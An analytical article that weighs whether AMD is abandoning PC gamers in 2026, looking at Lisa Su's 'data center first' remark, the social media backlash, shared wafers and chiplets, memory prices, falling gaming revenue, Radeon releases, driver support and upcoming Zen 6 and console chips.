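TechRadar reported on November 6 that gamers "aren't happy at all". On November 12, the AMD Gaming account on X posted a picture of someone walking along a beach, apparently hand in hand with a Radeon card, with the words "Never forget who was there for you at your lowest." According to Game Spark's *AMD公式「どん底のときに誰がそばにいたか忘れないで」* (2026), a Japanese report, the post came a few hours after Nvidia announced Jensen Huang's resignation. The replies were unfriendly, and many repeated Su's phrase back to AMD. Users also wrote a Community Note on the post. Community Notes are short pieces of context written and rated by X users, and X displays one only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful.

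AMD's Japanese account also met with a poor reception the next week, when it posted about how much AMD loves gamers after Su appeared at the new Austin branch of Micro Center, an American chain of computer shops. Haslam (2026), in *AMD’s Twitter brag that it ‘loves gamers’ met with savage Community Note*, quotes the account's claim that the company "values its interactions with gamers above all else". Fowler (2026), in *AMD Japan Says “AMD Loves Gamers,” and X’s Community Notes Brought Receipts*, called this a tough sell weeks after Su's remark. The wording made things worse because "above all else" ranks gamers first, and Su had just described AMD as "data center first".

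We can't tell from any of this how many gamers feel abandoned. People reply to a company's post mostly when they have something to say about it, and journalists tend to pick the sharpest replies. A Community Note is slightly better evidence because people with different views have to find it useful, but they can do so without being angry themselves. A survey of a random sample of PC gamers would be much more informative. Sales figures can't replace a survey at the moment, because high prices would have reduced sales whatever gamers thought of Su.

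Some of the gloomiest headlines also include reservations. The full headline of TechRadar's opinion piece *Abandoned by Nvidia and AMD, blamed by Sam Altman* ends with the writer "not giving up hope just yet".

The 2024 episode looked very similar. One article was titled *AMD made a statement that devastated gamers!* Another, *CEO Lisa Su says AMD is now a data center first company*, added the word "now", as headlines did again two years later. So the phrase has a poor record as a warning that AMD is abandoning gamers. In 2024, though, there was no memory shortage to make being a low priority worse for gamers.

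### AMD's answer and the case for Su

AMD has responded mostly by expressing affection for gamers. TechPowerUp's *AMD CTO Calls Weaker PC Demand Good News for Server Memory Supply* describes the combination of Su's phrase and AMD's social media posts as "a bit of an identity crisis". Benchmark.pl's *AMD mówi, że kocha graczy. Prawdziwe pieniądze zarabia gdzie indziej* (2026) contrasts AMD's assurances with its growing focus on data centers.

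Mark Papermaster gave the most substantial reply on December 1, when he assured investors that AMD remained committed to its client business. IT之家 added its own note that AMD had never said it would give up consumer processors. Both statements are about processors, and neither is a commitment to Radeon, the product gamers are most worried about.

In Windows Central, Hunt argued that AMD can be "data center first" and still care about gaming, and that Su was just telling investors where AMD makes its money. That fits the setting and Su's use of the phrase in 2024. But it is a poor answer to gamers on its own, because companies tend to spend where they earn. Hunt seems to have seen this, since another headline on the article says gamers have reason to be nervous and calls what AMD does next with its resources "the real story".

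### What would count as abandonment

A company abandons a group of customers when it decides to stop developing products for them, or to stop selling or supporting the ones it has, with no plan to start again. Two other things can feel the same to a customer:

- Lower priority means that the company still develops, sells and supports the products, but serves someone else first when it is short of something. The customer may wait longer or have less choice.
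- A price rise outside the company's control comes from its suppliers. If memory makers charge $100 more for what goes on a graphics card, the card costs more even if AMD's plans haven't changed at all.

A price rise caused by expensive memory can reverse when memory gets cheaper, and a company can change its priorities within a few quarters. Canceling a graphics chip is much harder to undo, because designing a new one takes years and the engineers will have moved to other work.

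AMD hasn't abandoned gamers, because it keeps releasing graphics cards, even though gaming brings in only roughly 6% of its revenue, not counting the Ryzen processors that gamers buy. That small share is a reason to watch the company, since it would lose little by leaving. The cards do have to be worth buying, or a company could release one token product a year and still count as serving gamers.

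Suppose another company keeps its gaming brand but has stopped designing new gaming chips. It has abandoned gamers, even if sales of its old cards keep revenue healthy for two more years. Revenue is therefore a bad test in both cases. The useful evidence is what the company is designing and whether it still updates the software for cards people already own.

Outsiders learn about a canceled chip late, if at all, but the usual gap between generations gives a rough guide to when the next one is due. AMD launched the Radeon RX 6000 series in November 2020, the RX 7000 in December 2022 and the RX 9000 in March 2025, so the gaps were 25 and 27 months. A third gap of that length would end between April and June 2027, so the lack of a new generation before then would not prove that AMD is abandoning gamers.

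### The gamers' argument in three steps

Most of the angry replies assume something like this:

1. When data centers and gaming need the same resource, AMD gives it to data centers.
2. AMD is in fact taking resources from gaming products in this way.
3. As a result, those products are worse, scarcer or more expensive than they would have been.

AMD probably does favor its data center business over gaming, given Data Center's much higher margin and Su's account of where AMD's research went. But this preference hurts gamers only if the two businesses compete for the same limited resources.

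So the argument depends on whether gaming and data center chips need the same resources, and the overlap varies a lot from one resource to another.

### Wafers and the chips that servers and desktops share

TSMC makes AMD's chips on several manufacturing processes, which are named in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for newer processes. Chips made on different processes don't normally compete for wafers, which is also true at Intel.

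| TSMC process | Gaming products | Data center products |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 nm | Most console chips, the input and output part of desktop Ryzens | The input and output part of Turin |
| 4 nm | Radeon RX 9000 chips, the cores of Ryzen 9000 | The cores of most Turin chips |
| 3 nm | No major current product | The densest Turin chips, part of the MI455X |
| 2 nm | Consumer Zen 6, probably | Venice, the rest of the MI455X |

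The accelerators behind most of AMD's planned AI growth aren't made on the same process as today's Radeon cards, so an order for more MI455X chips doesn't directly reduce the supply of gaming cards. EPYC competes more closely with Radeon for manufacturing capacity, since most Turin chips use the same 4 nm process as the RX 9000 series.

Ryzen and EPYC processors share parts as well as a manufacturing process. AMD builds both from chiplets, small pieces of silicon that it combines in one package, and most Turin chips contain the same eight-core chiplet as the desktop Ryzen 9000. An eight-core Ryzen 7 needs one chiplet and a 128-core EPYC needs 16. That EPYC had a list price of about $13,000 at launch, or roughly $810 per chiplet, while the Ryzen 7 9700X launched at $359. Big cloud companies pay far less than the list price, and the server chip has other expensive parts, so the real difference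 is smaller. Still, if AMD had too few chiplets for both, it would have a good reason to use them in EPYC processors.

Gamers also benefit from AMD's use of the same chiplets in servers and desktops. Server customers help pay for a core design that would be difficult to finance from desktop sales alone, and AMD then sells that design in a $359 processor. AMD can also sort the chiplets, putting the most power-efficient ones into servers and the fastest into desktops, so gamers and cloud companies may not want the same ones.

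The clearest benefit is the X3D line, AMD's best gaming processors. They have an extra layer of cache, a small and very fast memory, stacked with the cores. AMD brought this technology to EPYC server chips in March 2022 and to its first X3D gaming processor in April. AMD might still have developed it without a server business, but would have had less reason to spend the money.

In the next generation, gamers may compete more directly with AMD's most profitable customers for wafers. As server customers move to Venice, they should free some 4 nm capacity, which would help the supply of current Ryzen and Radeon chips. But if consumer Zen 6 processors use 2 nm cores, they will need the same scarce early wafers as Venice and the MI455X, in a year when AMD expects its data center business to more than double.

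### Packaging, memory, engineers and money

Advanced packaging is one of the tightest limits on AI accelerator production, but it matters little to most gamers because ordinary Ryzen and Radeon chips use simpler methods. The X3D processors are an exception, because stacking their cache takes specialized equipment, and AMD also stacks silicon in its Instinct accelerators. If AMD ran short of that equipment, its best gaming chips would be at risk. No reports so far suggest this has happened.

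Memory is the only resource for which an AMD executive has openly connected the client and data center businesses. IT之家 reports that Papermaster described their supply chains as flexible enough to shift some memory to servers. The remark drew criticism. GamesRadar+ wrote that an "AMD chief", referring to Papermaster and not Su, had suggested it was good that fewer people can afford RAM. PC Format's *CTO AMD twierdzi, że malejąca liczba zakupów komputerów osobistych „uwolni więcej pamięci* (2026) concluded that AMD's leaders see the shrinking consumer business as less and less of a problem.

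In his account, PC sales fall first, so memory is not quite being taken from gamers. A gamer who still wants a PC at the current price can buy one.

A stronger version of the gamers' complaint is that data centers made memory expensive and AMD sells to data centers. By AMD's specifications, one Helios rack holds 31 terabytes of HBM, as many gigabytes as about 1,900 graphics cards with 16 GB each. AMD is therefore helping to push up the price of the memory on its own Radeon cards. But it buys much less memory than Nvidia, and if it stopped making accelerators, its customers would try to buy Nvidia's, and most of the memory would go into those instead.

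AMD's engineering effort is harder to divide between gaming and data centers. AMD had two families of graphics designs, RDNA for gaming and CDNA for data centers, and announced in 2024 that it would merge them into UDNA. The Verge's *AMD is turning its back on flagship gaming GPUs* described the result as aimed at AI first. The merger could hurt gamers if engineers devote chip area to AI features that games hardly use. It could also help them, because one team's work would serve both markets and Radeon would benefit from a far larger research budget. Games increasingly use AI themselves, to sharpen images and add frames, so gaming and data center needs are closer than they were ten years ago. Tests of the first gaming cards with the merged design should show whether it helps or hurts gamers.

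A lack of money is the least convincing reason to think AMD is abandoning gamers. Its $5 billion investment in Anthropic is more than six times its third-quarter gaming revenue, so it can afford to design a graphics card. A poor expected return would be a more likely reason for AMD to cancel one.

### Why gaming revenue fell by 40%

The 40% fall in the third quarter is the figure gamers cite most, and it looks different over a longer period.

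| AMD's gaming revenue | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter | $648 million | $1.12 billion | $779 million |
| Third quarter | $462 million | $1.30 billion | $773 million |

Gaming revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 67% higher than two years earlier and almost the same as in the second quarter. The year-over-year decline was steeper than the second quarter's 31% because revenue had been higher in the third quarter of 2025 than in the second. Both 2024 and 2025 were somewhat unusual. In 2024 Sony and Microsoft were using up chips they already had, and in 2025 they were ordering again just as the RX 9000 cards arrived.

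AMD's gaming revenue combines semi-custom console chips with Radeon graphics, and AMD doesn't publish the split. AMD blamed the second-quarter drop mainly on semi-custom chips, according to PCWPlus' *Az AMD gamingből jövő bevétele hatalmasat zuhant, de nem hiányzunk nekik*. TechSpot reports that both semi-custom and graphics revenue fell in the third quarter.

Assuming, for illustration, that consoles brought in two thirds of the $1.30 billion in the third quarter of 2025, Radeon would have brought in about $433 million.

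| If console revenue fell by | Console revenue now | Radeon revenue now | Change in Radeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $606 million | $167 million | −61% |
| 40% | $519 million | $254 million | −41% |
| 50% | $433 million | $340 million | −21% |
| 60% | $346 million | $427 million | −1% |

The same headline figure could therefore reflect either a collapse in Radeon sales or a modest dip. The middle rows seem the most plausible because AMD named both causes.

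Console revenue was going to fall anyway. The PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series X and S went on sale in November 2020, and by now most people who want a console have one. In February 2026, Su forecast that semi-custom revenue would drop by a significant double-digit percentage that year, as the consoles entered the seventh year of their cycle. Console makers usually cut prices late in a generation to attract the remaining buyers. Prices have risen sharply instead, which must have made the decline worse. PCWPlus notes that newer products, among them Valve's Steam Machine, a small gaming PC with an AMD chip, could not fully make up for the decline.

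Sony and Microsoft decide the orders, so falling console revenue is poor evidence that AMD is neglecting gamers. Radeon sales are more relevant. According to TechSpot's *AMD's data center business just more than doubled*, Su said in August that gaming graphics revenue had fallen because component costs had raised card prices and hurt demand. AMD also expected gaming to keep declining, according to Roach.

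Su has an interest in blaming demand, but her explanation can be checked. If AMD were diverting chips from Radeon to data centers, Radeon cards should be hard to find. But a PC Format headline said Radeon was outselling GeForce because of a $700 price difference and better availability. Such reports often cover a single retailer, so this one can't show much about the whole market, but it is some evidence against a Radeon shortage.

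### Radeon cards and prices in 2026

AMD released very little for desktop graphics in 2026. TechSpot lists one new card, the entry-level Radeon RX 9050, which came out in July. It has 8 GB of memory in some markets and only 4 GB in some prebuilt PCs. TechSpot scored it 30 out of 100. AMD also brought the RX 9070 GRE, previously sold only in China, to more countries.

AMD has released few gaming cards in 2026, and a token card like the RX 9050 does little to show that it isn't abandoning gamers. But 2024, the last year without a new generation, was similar. AMD released the RX 7600 XT that January, and in February it began worldwide sales of another card that had been exclusive to China, the RX 7900 GRE. The RX 9000 series followed a year later. The small number of releases in 2026 is therefore normal for this stage of the product cycle, though the 4 GB version of the RX 9050 looks like a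 result of the memory shortage.

AMD has withdrawn from the top of the gaming graphics card market, at least for now. Its best card of the previous generation, the RX 7900 XTX, launched at $999, and its best of the current one, the RX 9070 XT, launched at $599. AMD had no card to compete with Nvidia's RTX 5090, which launched at $1,999. According to The Verge, Jack Huynh, who runs AMD's PC and graphics business, said in 2024 that he wanted to build market share at lower prices because the "King of the Hill" cards hadn't persuaded enough buyers to leave Nvidia.

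A gamer who wants the fastest card at any price could fairly say that AMD has abandoned that part of the market. AMD chose to stop serving it before the memory shortage. But most gamers never buy such cards, and Huynh planned to do more for those who spend less. The Verge's headline connected the decision to AI, although Huynh attributed it to Nvidia's dominance in expensive cards.

His plan now has a problem because the cheaper cards have become expensive too. TechSpot found the 16 GB RX 9060 XT selling for an average of roughly $200 (57%) above its official price of $350 across ten countries. Nvidia's rival card, the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti, was about $300 (70%) above its launch price of $429. AMD's card remains the better value of the two.

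AMD might raise prices again in November for the kits of graphics chips and GDDR6 memory it sells to card makers, according to an October headline listed with 3DM's *AMD第三季度营收创134亿美元纪录！游戏业务同比下滑40%* (2026).

Memory could explain most of the $200 increase, but its exact share is uncertain. If 16 GB of GDDR6 cost $50 before the shortage and the price then quadrupled, as it did for some PC memory kits, memory would add $150. Card makers, shops and AMD would account for the other $50. The $50 starting price for the memory is a guess.

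AMD's profit margin is a weak check on whether it is exploiting the shortage. Say a kit sells for $200 and earns AMD $60, a margin of 30%. If memory adds $100 to AMD's costs and AMD raises the price to $300, it still earns $60, but the margin falls to 20%. A company that was profiting from the shortage would keep its margin at 30% or raise it. The margin for AMD's Client and Gaming segment fell from 21% to 15% over the year, which shows no sign of a windfall. But Ryzen makes up most of that segment, so this can't settle the question for Radeon.

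### Software for older cards

AMD's software is better evidence than its new cards that the company isn't abandoning gamers. FSR, its counterpart to Nvidia's DLSS, makes games run faster by having the graphics card draw them at a lower resolution and then reconstructing a sharper image. AMD introduced the much improved AI version, FSR 4, in 2025 for RX 9000 cards only. According to headlines listed with 3DM, an October 2026 driver brought FSR 4.1 to the RX 6000 series ahead of schedule, and AMD and Microsoft had confirmed it for the current Xbox consoles.

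The RX 6000 cards are up to six years old. AMD earns nothing directly from improving them, and an owner who gets more speed from an old card has less reason to buy a new one. A company preparing to leave the gaming market would be unlikely to make such improvements.

AMD's record here is uneven, however. In October 2025 it moved the RX 5000 and RX 6000 series to a separate line of maintenance drivers, and had to reassure angry owners that updates for new games would continue. FSR still trails Nvidia's software in places. AMD is working on its own version of DLSS's frame generation, but according to another 3DM headline it has given no date for the improvements.

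### Zen 6, the next Radeon and new consoles

AMD's commitment to gamers is most believable in its processor business. It released the Ryzen 7 9850X3D in 2026 and apparently plans consumer Zen 6 chips for 2027. A Zen 6 chip has already appeared in a benchmark database with single-core performance 24% higher, according to a headline listed with 3DM. The finished product may perform differently, but the entry suggests that working chips exist.

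AMD has also promised to support its current desktop socket, AM5, through at least 2027. If the new processors fit it, as most observers expect, owners of recent AMD desktops could upgrade without buying new memory, which would matter more than usual during a shortage. Competition from Intel gives AMD another reason to follow through.

Radeon has less protection, because AMD has a small share of the graphics card market and each card needs expensive memory. Postponing the next generation until memory is cheaper could make business sense for AMD, but it could also leave gamers waiting until 2028 or later.

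But consoles make it unlikely that AMD will stop designing gaming graphics. Su said in February 2026 that AMD's chip for Microsoft's next Xbox was on course for a launch in 2027, although high memory prices may have changed Microsoft's plans since. Sony and AMD have described graphics technology they are developing together for a future console. Microsoft and Sony both need modern gaming graphics, and their orders help pay for designs that AMD can reuse in Radeon cards.

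If the new consoles arrive and AMD still has no new Radeon generation by the middle of 2028, more than three years after the RX 9000, it will have had the designs and chosen not to sell them to PC gamers. Expensive memory might excuse that for a while, but if memory is cheap again by then, "abandoned" would be fair.
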